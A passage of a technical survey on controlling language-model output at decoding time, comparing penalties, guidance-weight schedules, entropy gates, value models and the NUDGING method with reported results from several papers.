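A training text shows only one next token at each position, so the scorer learns little about the others. Troshin and colleagues therefore draw a random token at each position and add the square of its Δ to the loss. This teaches the scorer to leave unrelated tokens at the baseline. If it leaves every candidate there, the base model's distribution doesn't change. The penalty narrows the spread of scores most among tokens that rarely or never appeared in that context during training, where the scorer is least reliable.

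In the detoxification ablation with k = 20, removing the penalty slightly worsened perplexity and left the reduction in toxicity about the same. Removing the baseline as well left fluency adequate but slightly worse. The penalty and baseline have a small benefit, perhaps because the top-k set had already excluded most unrelated tokens.

Troshin and colleagues also tried a hard bound, using a sigmoid to keep the scores between 0 and 1 and training with a matching loss. On 1,000 prompts, this version had a slightly worse trade-off between toxicity and fluency than the unbounded one. The test doesn't separate the effect of the bound from that of the new loss, but it provides no evidence that bounding the raw reward helps.

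Their reruns also show how little a value of β means without its scorer. One version of RAD-Q learned to imitate RAD's reward model and the other learned directly from the toxicity labels. MAUVE here compares guided with unguided text, and k is 20:

| β | Scorer | Toxicity | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | RAD | 0.149 | 12.64 | 0.93 |
| 100 | RAD-Q, imitating RAD | 0.160 | 12.67 | 0.95 |
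| 100 | RAD-Q, from labels | 0.143 | 14.79 | 0.93 |
| 300 | RAD | 0.099 | 19.08 | 0.69 |
| 300 | RAD-Q, imitating RAD | 0.097 | 24.53 | 0.75 |
| 300 | RAD-Q, from labels | 0.102 | 45.82 | 0.65 |

At β = 300, the three scorers reached nearly the same toxicity, but the highest perplexity was 2.4 times the lowest. RAD and the imitation also rank differently on the two fluency measures, since RAD had lower perplexity but the imitation stayed closer to the unguided text.

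### Clipping and normalising token scores

Explicit clipping is rare in guided decoding. The clearest recent example, *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026), uses it in reinforcement learning. When computing a reward, it clips each token's contribution to between −γ and γ so that outliers can't dominate, then applies tanh to keep the sum between −1 and 1. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) addresses the same problem during decoding with a relative threshold instead of a cap. Its score compares a preference-tuned model with the version before that tuning. The score is unreliable for improbable tokens, so maximising it without constraints typically produces degenerate text.

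None of the work discussed here tests clipping alone. A proper test would switch only clipping on and off, with the same scorer and candidate set, and compare fluency at the same level of reward.

Normalisation is more common, but it doesn't carry over easily to tokens. *DARC* (2026) normalises the rewards of whole candidate responses, subtracting the average for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation, so that scores from several reward models become comparable. At the level of single tokens, subtracting the average would change nothing, and dividing by the standard deviation could do harm. After "middle", the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 3, and dividing by their standard deviation reduces the gap from 3 to 2.3. But scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.03 would also end up with a gap of 2.3, so a negligible preference would guide the text as strongly as a large one.

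A larger candidate set makes this worse. If one of k tokens scores higher than the others, which all tie, the gap after the division is k/√(k − 1), regardless of its original size. For k = 50 the gap is 7.1, which at w = 1 is enough to overcome odds of 960 to 1.

Fixed statistics avoid this problem. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) tries to stop image-and-text models from describing things that aren't in the picture. At each step, it measures how much the next token depends on the image. It standardises this signal with an average and standard deviation from a separate calibration set, so a weak signal stays weak. It then converts the result to a steering strength between a set minimum and maximum, and lowers the maximum according to the model's confidence.

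Another way is to shrink the guidance according to the base model's own certainty. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) sets the strength at each token to

ω = ω_max · (1 − (p₁ − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities before guidance. With a maximum of 3, the rule would give our sentiment scorer a weight of 0.21 after "middle" and 2.85 after "was". "Wonderful" would have a chance of 0.19%, and "beautiful" would still be almost certain. However, this is a discount and not a cap. At a maximum of 40, the weight after "middle" would be 2.8, and "wonderful" would win again. The rule also weakens guidance where the base model is confident of a harmful word.

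*Anchored Decoding* (2026), designed to reduce copyright risk, directly limits the KL divergence of each step's distribution from a safe model. Many steps need little of a constant per-step budget, so the method carries the unused part over to later steps while keeping the total for the whole text under a fixed limit. This suits copyright, where the total matters, but could be risky for fluency. With a budget of 0.1 nats per step, 58 steps that use none of it would leave 5.8 nats available, as much as guidance at w = 3 uses after "middle", and a single broken sentence could use up all of it.

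## Changing the guidance weight along the text

Deng and Raffel use one β for the whole text, so guidance is as strong at token 100 as at token 1. A schedule replaces the constant with a weight w_t that depends on the position t:

q_t(v) ∝ p_t(v) · exp(w_t · r_t(v)) for v in C_t

The scorer and the candidate set C_t stay the same while the guidance weight changes. In some methods, the strength of the guidance changes without an explicit schedule. GeDi's division by length, for example, makes its guidance fade as the text grows.

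### The main shapes

The table compares five schedules for a text of n = 100 tokens, where W is the highest weight. Total guidance is the sum of the weights. The "risky tokens" are the positions with a weight above 2.29, the weight at which greedy decoding would write "wonderful" after "The painting hung in the middle".

| Shape | w_t | Total at W = 3 | Risky tokens at W = 3 | W for a total of 300 | Risky tokens at that W |
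|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | W | 300 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Linear fall | W · (1 − (t − 1)/(n − 1)) | 150 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| Linear rise | W · (t − 1)/(n − 1) | 150 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| Exponential rise from W/10 | W · 10^((t − n)/(n − 1)) | 118 | 12 | 7.6 | 52 |
| First 20 tokens only | W if t ≤ 20, otherwise 0 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

A falling schedule with the same peak weight as a constant one applies only half as much guidance in total, so if its text is more fluent, weaker guidance may be the reason. To match the constant schedule's total, the falling schedule needs twice the peak weight. Applying the whole total to the first 20 tokens requires a weight of 15 on each, which would multiply the odds of "wonderful" by about 3 × 10¹⁹.

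The total guidance weight is only a rough measure of its effect. After "The painting was", a weight of 1 already gives "beautiful" an 86% chance, so adding more weight at that position has little further effect.

### Two opposed arguments

One argument for strong guidance early is that the first tokens set the direction of a response, which the base model then tends to follow by itself. But a scorer can't predict much about a finished text from its first few words, which is a reason to keep early guidance weak. Both arguments can be true, and a short derivation shows how they combine.

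Let R_t(v) be the average reward of the finished text if token v comes next, and let r_t(v) be the score the scorer gives v. Averages, variances and covariances are over the base model's next-token distribution.

1. A small weight w_t raises the expected final reward by about w_t · Cov(r_t, R_t).
2. It adds about w_t² · Var(r_t)/2 to the KL divergence from the base model.
3. To get the most reward for a given total divergence, maximise Σ w_t · Cov(r_t, R_t) − μ Σ w_t² · Var(r_t)/2, where μ is the price of divergence.
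4. Setting the derivative to zero gives w_t = (1/μ) · Cov(r_t, R_t)/Var(r_t).
5. With ρ_t for the correlation between r_t and R_t, and σ for a standard deviation, this becomes w_t = (1/μ) · ρ_t · σ(R_t)/σ(r_t).

The argument for strong early guidance rests on σ(R_t), which is large when the choice of token changes the final reward a lot. The argument for weak early guidance rests on ρ_t, which is small when the scores predict that reward poorly. These two effects can cancel. Suppose the scores have the same spread everywhere, σ(R_t) is 3 early and 1 late, and ρ_t is 0.3 early and 0.9 late. The product is 0.9 in both places, so the best schedule is constant.

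If the scorer were perfect, r_t would equal R_t and a constant weight would be best, because any extra importance of early tokens would already show up as larger differences in score. A schedule therefore corrects for errors in the scorer, and its best shape depends on the scorer. FUDGE trains its classifier on prefixes, so its scores should already partly reflect the importance of early tokens, while the scores that ARGS gives to short prefixes may be wrong in either direction.

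The derivation holds only for small weights, and it treats every nat of divergence as equally bad. An ungrammatical word early in a text can damage the text out of proportion to its share of the divergence, because every later token is conditioned on it.

### Evidence that early tokens matter more, and that early scores are worse

The most recent evidence for both arguments comes from one study of mathematical reasoning. In *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) let a small "draft" model write most of a solution and a stronger model contribute short passages. To find out when this help has the most effect, they disturbed the draft at different positions and counted how often the final text changed. Changes to one token and to eight tokens both had less influence the later they came.

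This supports early guidance, but less strongly than it seems. The measure counts any change in the final text, regardless of whether it affects the answer's quality. An early disturbance also has more tokens after it that can differ.

Trivedi and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict from the draft model's confidence so far whether the solution would fail. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed solution gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AUC for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen draft model was 0.60 after 16 tokens, 0.82 after 128 and 0.86 for the complete solution. On the harder MATH-500 problems, AUCs for three draft models were 0.45 to 0.56 after 16 tokens and only 0.57 to 0.59 after 128.

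The pattern probably holds for reward models too, since most of the response is still unwritten after 16 tokens. But a reward model differs from a predictor of wrong answers, and ranking candidates for one position is a different task from separating good solutions from bad ones. RAD's training probably makes the problem worse because it gives early prefixes little weight.

### Tests of falling and rising weights

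None of the work discussed here tests a positional schedule with a token-level reward model. A direct test would keep the scorer and the candidate set fixed, adjust the peak of each schedule until all the schedules gave the same average reward, and then compare fluency. The nearest evidence comes from two other kinds of steering.

*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) compared three schedules for activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations instead of changing token scores. The steering stayed constant, fell linearly to zero, or applied only to the first token. The experiments steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards another language, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style.

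Steering only the first token mostly failed, except for safety and formality, which the model shows by default. One test used an English prompt for two types of desert and steered the answer towards Italian. The first token was "Due", Italian for "two". Without further steering, the model continued it as English, writing "Due to the arid climate". So an early token can set a text in the wrong direction if the rest of the context favours a different continuation.

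Constant steering worked much better but produced nonsense at high strength. At a strength of 4, the answer about deserts was a jumble of Italian words. The falling schedule kept the steering effective and lowered perplexity at the same initial strength. For safety and formality, however, perplexity was still well above normal at high strength.

That comparison gave both schedules the same peak strength, so the falling schedule applied only half as much steering in total. For Italian, French and Spanish, constant steering already worked well at low strength, and halving a strong constant setting might have improved fluency just as much. The results show that the later part of a text often needs less steering than the earlier part, but not that a falling schedule works better than a weaker constant one.

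The best case for a rising weight comes from keywords. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, wanted GPT-2 Large to include given words in a text. Their guidance score is the similarity in meaning between a candidate and the nearest keyword still missing, with negative similarities set to zero. The weight is

w_t = w₀ · exp( c · (t − t_n)/(T − m − t_n) )

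where T is the maximum length, m is the number of missing keywords, t_n is the position of the last keyword written, and c sets how fast the weight grows. The weight goes back to w₀ each time a keyword appears. When only m positions are left, it becomes infinite and the program writes the remaining keywords.

The test was difficult, with five unrelated keywords in 90 tokens. Each row is the average of ten runs, and repetition is the share of repeated four-token sequences:

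| Weight | Keywords included | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| Constant, 5 | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| Constant, 10 | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| Constant, 20 | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |
| Rising from 5 | 100% | 58.4 | 3.5% |
| Rising from 10 | 100% | 70.5 | 6.4% |
| Rising from 20 | 100% | 235.8 | 10.6% |

The schedule that rises from 5 included more keywords than a constant weight of 20, with lower perplexity and about a quarter of the repetition. The starting weight mattered a great deal. When the schedule started at 20, perplexity was very high and varied so much between runs that the average means little.

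The paper's formula doesn't match its examples well. Pascual and colleagues suggest c = 100. In this test, that would raise the weight from 5 to over 50 by the second token, enough to force a keyword almost at once. Yet in one of their sample texts, the first keyword is the eleventh word. The weight probably rose more slowly in practice, so the exact schedule that produced the good results is uncertain.

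Keywords also suit a rising weight unusually well. A keyword has to appear only once before a deadline, so the weight can stay low while there is time for the keyword to fit naturally, then rise as the deadline approaches. Similarity to a keyword is as easy to compute at token 1 as at token 80, so unreliable early scores are not the reason for the rise. Rhymes and required endings have a similar deadline, but politeness and harmlessness have to hold throughout, since one rude sentence at the start spoils a response even if the rest is polite.

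In masked diffusion models, schedules run over denoising steps, the rounds in which the model fills in blanks, rather than over positions. *Commitment Before Realization* measured success on 13 tasks with 200 prompts each and found that the benefit of guidance often came early. Where guidance helped and the method found a switching point for the prompt, turning guidance off at that point did not meaningfully reduce success, even with many blanks left. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose the guidance strength during denoising. The learned schedules balanced control and quality better than fixed strengths, but they differed between tasks. Because an early denoising step can fill in words anywhere, both results are weak evidence about the first tokens of an ordinary text.

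### Weights that follow the state of the text

Position is only a stand-in for what matters, which is whether guidance is safe and useful at this point in this text. A program can try to measure that directly. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, multiply the guidance weight by a factor from a "regulator". Despite the title, the factor depends on the base model's predictions and not on a fixed schedule. The simpler version uses a list of words related to the attribute:

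w_t = w · K_t/τ

K_t is the total probability that the base model gives to the listed words, and τ is a threshold. Guidance is stronger than w when K_t is above τ and weaker when it is below.

For sentiment, suppose the list contains "wonderful", "beautiful" and "dull", and τ is 0.1. K_t is then 0.001 after "The painting hung in the middle" and 0.45 after "The painting was". A weight of 3 shrinks to 0.03 in the first case, where "wonderful" stays at about 0.1%, and grows to 13.5 in the second, where "beautiful" is almost certain. Including "dull" is important because a positive word also fits where the base model is about to write a negative one.

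Gu and colleagues show the same effect with the prompt "The potato" and military topics. Strong guidance without the regulator produced text that called the potato one of the world's first "war weapons". With the regulator, the text called it one of the first major crops and mentioned the military a sentence later, after "the British", where "army" and "navy" were already likely under the base model.

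They added the regulator to four existing methods and tested positive sentiment on two difficult openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 continuations each. The table shows the results for the word-list version. The "cost" is the rise in perplexity for each extra 10 percentage points of positive sentiment, estimated by fitting a line to results at many weights. The other columns compare the best setting of each method:

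| Method | Cost, original | Cost, regulated | Positive, original | Positive, regulated | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 | 53.1% | 57.5% | 36.2 | 36.5 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 | 55.2% | 60.5% | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 | 64.7% | 64.9% | 59.4 | 57.0 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 | 52.3% | 58.4% | 59.5 | 58.3 |

The cost fell by more than half in every case. The best settings improved much less, and human ratings of fluency rose by 0.30 points out of 5 for PPLM and by at most 0.05 for the other methods. With only two openings, the differences between the four methods may not mean much. But the improvement appears with four different scorers, so this is the strongest evidence here that varying the weight helps.

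Fluency improved more in detoxification. Here the list contains toxic words, so guidance is strong where the base model is likely to write one and weak elsewhere. On two prompts that provoke toxic text, the regulator lowered the perplexity of *DExperts* from 33.8 to 20.8, close to the unguided model's 19.6. Toxicity was about the same, at 30.9% with the regulator and 29.1% without it, compared with 74.6% for the unguided model. Unlike the relative threshold and the nucleus, the regulator guides most strongly where the base model gives a slur high probability.

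Gu and colleagues found military topics harder to handle with a word list because words like "tank" and "company" are military only in some contexts. Word lists also can't capture qualities such as a clickbait style. They trained a second version that predicts how relevant the next token will be to the attribute, but it usually did worse than the list, probably because its automatically produced training labels were noisy.

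Zhong and colleagues state that the regulator works poorly at high strength, although their main comparison doesn't include it. One reason may be that the formula multiplies the weight by a factor, which reduces guidance but doesn't cap it. In the example, the factor after "middle" is 0.01, and "wonderful" wins again once w exceeds 229. With a real vocabulary and a long list, this threshold would be lower because many listed words in the tail would add to K_t.

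### Risk, entropy and divergence as signals

A decoder could also set the weight by the estimated risk of a bad outcome, for example w_t = w · D_t, where D_t is the estimated probability that the current text will end badly. A text that is going well would then get almost no guidance. The decoder could instead estimate the risk D_t(v) for each candidate v and cap that candidate's probability at 1 − D_t(v) before rescaling. This lowers the probability of risky words without favouring any particular replacement. If "of" after "middle" had an estimated risk of 10%, its probability would be capped at 90%, and rescaling would bring it back up to 95.7%. "Wonderful" would stay near 0.1%.

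Experiments by Trivedi and colleagues give some support for using risk instead of position. They compared an on/off trigger for the stronger model, based on their failure predictor, with the best fixed schedule of calls. On GSM8K, the trigger was 5.3 to 20.0 percentage points more accurate across five pairs of models. On MATH-500, it was 7.0 to 13.5 points more accurate for some pairs, but less accurate than the fixed schedule where early prediction was poor or the stronger model wasn't good enough. A signal from the text is therefore better than a fixed schedule only if it is accurate early enough to act on.

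Entropy is easier to compute, since it needs no second model. A simple rule is

w_t = w · min(1, H_t/H₀)

where H_t is the entropy of the base model's distribution and H₀ is the level at which guidance reaches full strength. With w = 3 and H₀ = 1, the weight is 0.57 after "middle" and 3 after "was". "Wonderful" then has a chance of about 0.6%, compared with 89% at a constant weight of 3. Like the regulator, this is a discount, and a w of about 12 would be enough to break the sentence.

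Entropy can help show where several words would fit, but it is a poor predictor of whether the text is going wrong. In the GSM8K test, the entropy of a single token predicted failure with an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing, because the model could be confident on a wrong path or uncertain on a good one. A decoder could use risk to decide how much guidance the text needs and entropy to decide where to apply it.

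The last signal is the divergence between the guided and unguided next-token distributions. Scalena and colleagues use it to set the steering strength at each step, steering most where it changes the probabilities most, and report strong control with little loss of fluency. For example, once a model steered to answer in Italian is well into its answer, it continues in Italian even without steering, so the program can reduce the strength.

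With a reward model, the same rule could do harm. At w = 3, guidance moves the distribution by 5.8 nats after "middle" and by 1.6 after "was", so a rule that raises the weight with divergence would guide more strongly where guidance breaks the sentence. Applying a nucleus or a relative threshold first would fix this example, because guidance would then cause no divergence after "middle", and the rule would apply its full weight at positions like the one after "was".

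## Guiding some steps and leaving others alone

A weight that shrinks as the base model grows more certain still leaves some guidance at settled positions, so a large enough w breaks the sentence there after all. A gate removes guidance from those positions completely. At each step it is either open (g_t = 1) or closed (g_t = 0), and the rule becomes

q_t(v) ∝ p_t(v) · exp(w · r_t(v)) if the gate is open
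q_t(v) = p_t(v) if the gate is closed

A simple gate applies guidance only when the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, guidance is off after "The painting hung in the middle", where entropy is 0.19, and on after "The painting was", where entropy is 1.38. At both w = 3 and w = 300, "wonderful" keeps its base probability of 0.1% after the first prompt, while "beautiful" rises to over 99.9% after the second.

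### Divergence builds up only at open steps

Let Q be the distribution over whole texts that the gated decoder writes, and P the base model's.

1. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so log(Q/P) is the sum of log(q_t/p_t) over all steps.
2. Averaging over the texts that the gated decoder writes gives KL(Q‖P) = average of Σ KL(q_t‖p_t).
3. At a closed step q_t equals p_t, so that step adds 0.
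4. The total divergence is therefore the average of Σ KL(q_t‖p_t) over the open steps alone.

In a 128-token text where half the positions resemble the one after "middle" and half the one after "was", guiding every step at w = 3 produces a total divergence of about 474 nats, which the gate lowers to 103. At w = 1, the gate lowers the total only from 68 to 66 nats, because weak guidance hardly changes the distribution at settled positions. But the gate also lowers the chance of at least one misplaced "wonderful" from 72% to 6%, the base model's rate. The gate's benefit can therefore be much larger than the change in divergence suggests.

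Closing the gate at a step leaves the base model's next-token probabilities unchanged, but those probabilities depend on the text so far. If an earlier guided step put an odd word into that text, the base model continues from that word.

### Entropy or the top probability

Low entropy is a reasonable sign of a grammatical word, because such words tend to be predictable. *ECO Decoding* (2025), which uses entropy to set the guidance strength in dialogue, reports the DialoGPT models' entropy for each part of speech. Entropy was relatively low for prepositions (such as "of"), determiners and punctuation.

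Other gates use only the probability of the most likely token and apply guidance when it is low. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) uses such a gate for contrastive decoding. When confidence is low, the method replaces the tokens predicted most confidently in the recent text with placeholders, computes a second prediction from this altered context and subtracts it from the first. When confidence is high, it leaves the prediction unchanged, so a token like "orn" after "unic" can't be penalised merely because both predictions favour it.

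Entropy and the top probability usually agree, but not always:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Entropy gate at 1 | Top-probability gate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96%, 3%, 0.9%, 0.1% (after "middle") | 0.19 | closed | closed |
| 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% (after "was") | 1.38 | open | open |
| 50%, 50% | 0.69 | closed | closed |
| 85%, and 1,500 tokens at 0.01% each | 1.52 | open | closed |

In the last row, the long tail raises the entropy even though one token is far more probable than any other. If the scorer gives a tail token 3 points more than the top token, greedy decoding picks the tail token once w exceeds 3.02. An open gate doesn't prevent this, so the decoder still needs a candidate set, preferably a relative threshold, which removes this whole tail.

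The third row shows the opposite problem. Suppose the base model is evenly split between a word that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The choice decides the whole reply, yet both gates stay closed. Entropy can't exceed 0.69 with only two possible tokens, so an entropy above 1 requires at least three.

When the top probability is below 0.4, entropy is always at least 1.05, so an entropy gate at 1 opens at every step where a top-probability gate at 0.4 does, and at some others.

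### A value model for unfinished text

Hu and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of gates in reward-guided decoding. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), guides fewer steps, so each score matters more. Because of this, and because ordinary reward models are unreliable on unfinished text, Hu and colleagues trained a value model that estimates from a partial response how good the whole response will be.

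The training data were about 117,000 pairs of prompts and responses from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and UltraFeedback, which covers helpfulness and honesty. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave each complete response a reward R. Let V_t be the value model's estimate after t of the response's T tokens. The usual loss compares every estimate with R:

token-level loss = (1/T) Σ (V_t − R)²

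Hu and colleagues compare only the average estimate with R:

aggregate loss = ((1/T) Σ V_t − R)²

For a three-token response with a reward of 6, estimates of 2, 9 and 7 have a token-level loss of 8.7 but an aggregate loss of 0. The aggregate loss lets the value model give higher values to some parts of a response than to others.

Hu and colleagues object that the token-level loss ties each partial response to the reward of one particular ending, when its value should be an average over all possible endings. The token-level loss would produce that average with enough data, but beyond the first few words, nearly every partial response occurs only once in the training data. The aggregate loss, however, constrains only the average of the token estimates, so the differences between tokens could be noise.

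To check this, Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into 200 held-out responses at four positions. The table shows the result for one model and dataset, as the number of standard deviations by which the phrase scored below the rest of the response:

| Position of the phrase | Token-level loss | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.23 | 2.09 |
| One quarter | 1.20 | 4.53 |
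| Middle | 1.28 | 4.80 |
| Three quarters | 1.68 | 4.78 |

The model with the aggregate loss detected the nonsense anywhere in the response, while the other model responded strongly only to nonsense at the start. The aggregate loss also did better on empty but fluent filler (2.36 against 1.04) and on a repeated sentence (1.79 against 0.69). Unlike our sentiment scorer, the value model penalises some kinds of bad text, so if SIA writes readable text, the value model may be part of the reason.

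With Qwen3-1.7B guided at every step, the aggregate loss also raised the average reward from 12.99 to 16.25 on harmful prompts and from 3.13 to 5.53 on general instructions. Both losses outperformed ARGS and Transfer Q*, a method that looks several tokens ahead.

### Four gates compared

With the value model fixed, Hu and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the steps to guide:

- The random gate opens with a fixed probability, which shows whether it matters where guidance happens.
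- The position gate opens for the first tokens of the response and then stays closed.
- The entropy gate opens when entropy is above a threshold. A variant uses the ratio of the current entropy to the previous one, to catch sudden rises.
- The attention gate measures how far back in the text the model is looking. A long reach may mean that a new idea is about to begin. Since the next token doesn't exist yet, the gate uses the attention at the previous one. It also has a ratio variant.

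Hu and colleagues tested two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 100 prompts from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, and 100 from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. They varied each gate's setting to cover a range of steering ratios. They scored the responses with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This model did not produce the labels used to train the value model, but it comes from the same series as the one that did, so the two may share some biases.

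The entropy gate with a plain threshold did best at nearly every steering ratio. The random gate did worse throughout, so guiding fewer steps isn't enough by itself. The attention gates gave less consistent gains.

The position gate did well on harmful prompts at low steering ratios, but its gains soon levelled off, and it did badly on general instructions. The positions where the entropy gate opened help explain this. It opened mostly near the start on harmful prompts, where the tokens determine whether the model refuses or complies, but throughout the response on general instructions. Guiding only the opening tokens can therefore work for refusals, but a helpful answer depends on important choices throughout.

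### How many steps to guide, and how strongly

In the main experiments, SIA steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Each value model was the same size as the model it guided. The prompts were the complete HEx-PHI and AlpacaEval sets and TruthfulQA, whose questions can elicit common misconceptions. The program sampled from the top 10 tokens, with w = 1 and at most 256 tokens per response.

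For nearly all models, reward peaked at a steering ratio between 20% and 80%. Guiding more steps brought no further gain and sometimes lowered the reward. The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 for all three kinds of prompt, but the steering ratio at that threshold varied. Harmful prompts made the models less certain, so the gate opened more often. The entropy threshold is therefore more convenient to set than the steering ratio, because one value can serve several tasks.

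The gate also saves computation. Guiding every step, as ARGS does, takes about ten extra predictions per token, but the average falls to two if the gate opens at 20% of steps. At that ratio, SIA usually matched a method that writes eight complete responses and keeps the one with the highest value, with roughly a quarter of the computation. A smaller value model, with 4 billion parameters, could also guide Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the best steering ratio was often even lower.

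Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to score responses from 1 to 10, with 100 prompts of each kind. This table compares guidance at every step with the entropy gate:

| Base model | Prompts | Reward, every step | Reward, gated | GPT-4o, every step | GPT-4o, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful | 12.86 | 12.66 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
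| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 1.34 | 0.95 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 1.54 | 1.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

The gate clearly raised the reward only for the Qwen models on general instructions. On harmful prompts, guiding every step gave a slightly higher reward for all three models. So at w = 1, the gate mainly reduced the number of guided steps while keeping the reward similar. The top-10 set and the moderate weight probably prevented most of the damage that guidance at settled steps could have done.

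The gate became more useful at larger weights. Hu and colleagues tested 100 prompts of each kind, raising the weight w as far as infinity, where the program takes the highest-valued of the ten candidates. With guidance at every step, a larger weight didn't reliably help, and it considerably lowered the reward of both Qwen models on general instructions. With the gate, stronger guidance could reach a higher reward than guidance at every step, as we would expect from the painting example.

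*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* reports a similar result for a gradual version of the gate, which weakens guidance as the gap between the two most likely tokens widens. When the model wrote full answers, fixed guidance worked only at strengths of about 0.2 to 0.3, because early changes affected everything that followed. With the gradual gate, accuracy still improved at maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0.

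### What the rewards leave out

All these results measure reward or accuracy, which can stay high while the text gets worse. Hu and colleagues don't report perplexity or diversity for guided text, so their results don't show how guidance changes the writing. They do measure repetition and variety in text from the unguided base models. About 17% to 21% of three-word sequences were repeats in the Llama models' text, compared with 3% to 7% in the Qwen models' text. They use this difference to explain why guided Llama base models still fell short of their instruction-trained versions on helpfulness and honesty. It shows that guidance can't easily make up for a base model's poor writing.

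GPT-4o's instructions asked about helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so its scores reflect fluency only indirectly.

The paper also gives complete sample outputs for six prompts, in which guidance at every step mostly produced grammatical text with faults in its content. The fully guided Qwen3-1.7B named Jim Hightower when asked who first refused to give up her bus seat during the civil rights movement, but it named Rosa Parks when the gate was open at 30% of steps. The fully guided Llama-3.2-1B replied with another question when asked for American winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. Hu and colleagues chose these examples, so the samples can't show how often either fault occurs. But they suggest that, at w = 1 and with ten candidates, too much guidance can damage the content even when the text stays grammatical.

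The entropy of the next-token distribution is another indirect clue to fluency. Moderate gated guidance lowered average entropy, but beyond a certain steering ratio or weight, it rose again. Hu and colleagues think that excessive guidance replaces tokens the model was sure of with noise. That would make the model less certain how to continue, as Holtzman and colleagues observed after unlikely tokens. But entropy isn't a reliable measure of fluency because, like perplexity, it is also low when text is stuck in a loop.

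### Nudging, where a small model supplies the word

A gated decoder doesn't need a scorer. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small model already trained to follow instructions, called the nudging model, to write a word whenever a large base model has low confidence in its own prediction.

The method relies on the observation that instruction training tends to change a model's choices where the base model is uncertain. Fei and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions and marked every position where the trained version's most likely token ranked below third in the base model. In tests with Llama-2-70b on school mathematics problems, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of all positions. Applying guidance only below that threshold would therefore cover most of the marked positions and leave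 nearly nine tenths of the text alone.

One round of Nudging works like this:

1. The base model writes greedily as long as its top probability is at or above a threshold γ.
2. When the top probability falls below γ, the nudging model writes a short continuation of up to 16 tokens.
3. If that continuation ends the response, the program keeps all of it and stops.
4. Otherwise the program keeps only the first word, and the base model carries on from there.

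With γ = 0.4, the base model would write "of" after "The painting hung in the middle", while the nudging model would supply the word after "The painting was".

At an open step, the base model's probabilities don't affect the choice. This is a stronger intervention than any finite guidance weight, and no candidate set limits it. The text still usually stays fluent because the nudging model is itself a language model that conditions on all the preceding text, and because several words usually fit where the base model gives no word a high probability.

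Errors can still occur where one model takes over from the other. Fei and colleagues first tried inserting single tokens. The nudging model often began with "Sure", which the base model completed as "Surely", and the answer that followed was usually worse. Inserting whole words fixed this, but one of their sample answers still ends with "Those this helps!", presumably because a word from one model didn't fit the other's continuation.

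The method also needs rules against loops. If the base model repeats a long passage already in the answer, the program discards the repetition and takes the next word from the nudging model. If the nudging model supplies the same word three times in a row, generation stops.

The nudging model usually wrote about 10% of the tokens. On a set of open-ended instructions, its share was 15.7% with Llama-2, 5.5% with Gemma-2 and 17.9% with OLMo. Most of its words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "1." or "Here", while the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. The next table gives average accuracy on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge:

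| Model family | Large base model | Small trained model | Nudging | Large trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

In each family, the combination did much better than either part alone and came close to or slightly passed the large trained model. Some of the gain may come from stopping at the right time, because the program took the last number in the response as the answer on the mathematics tests, and base models sometimes finish one question and start writing another.

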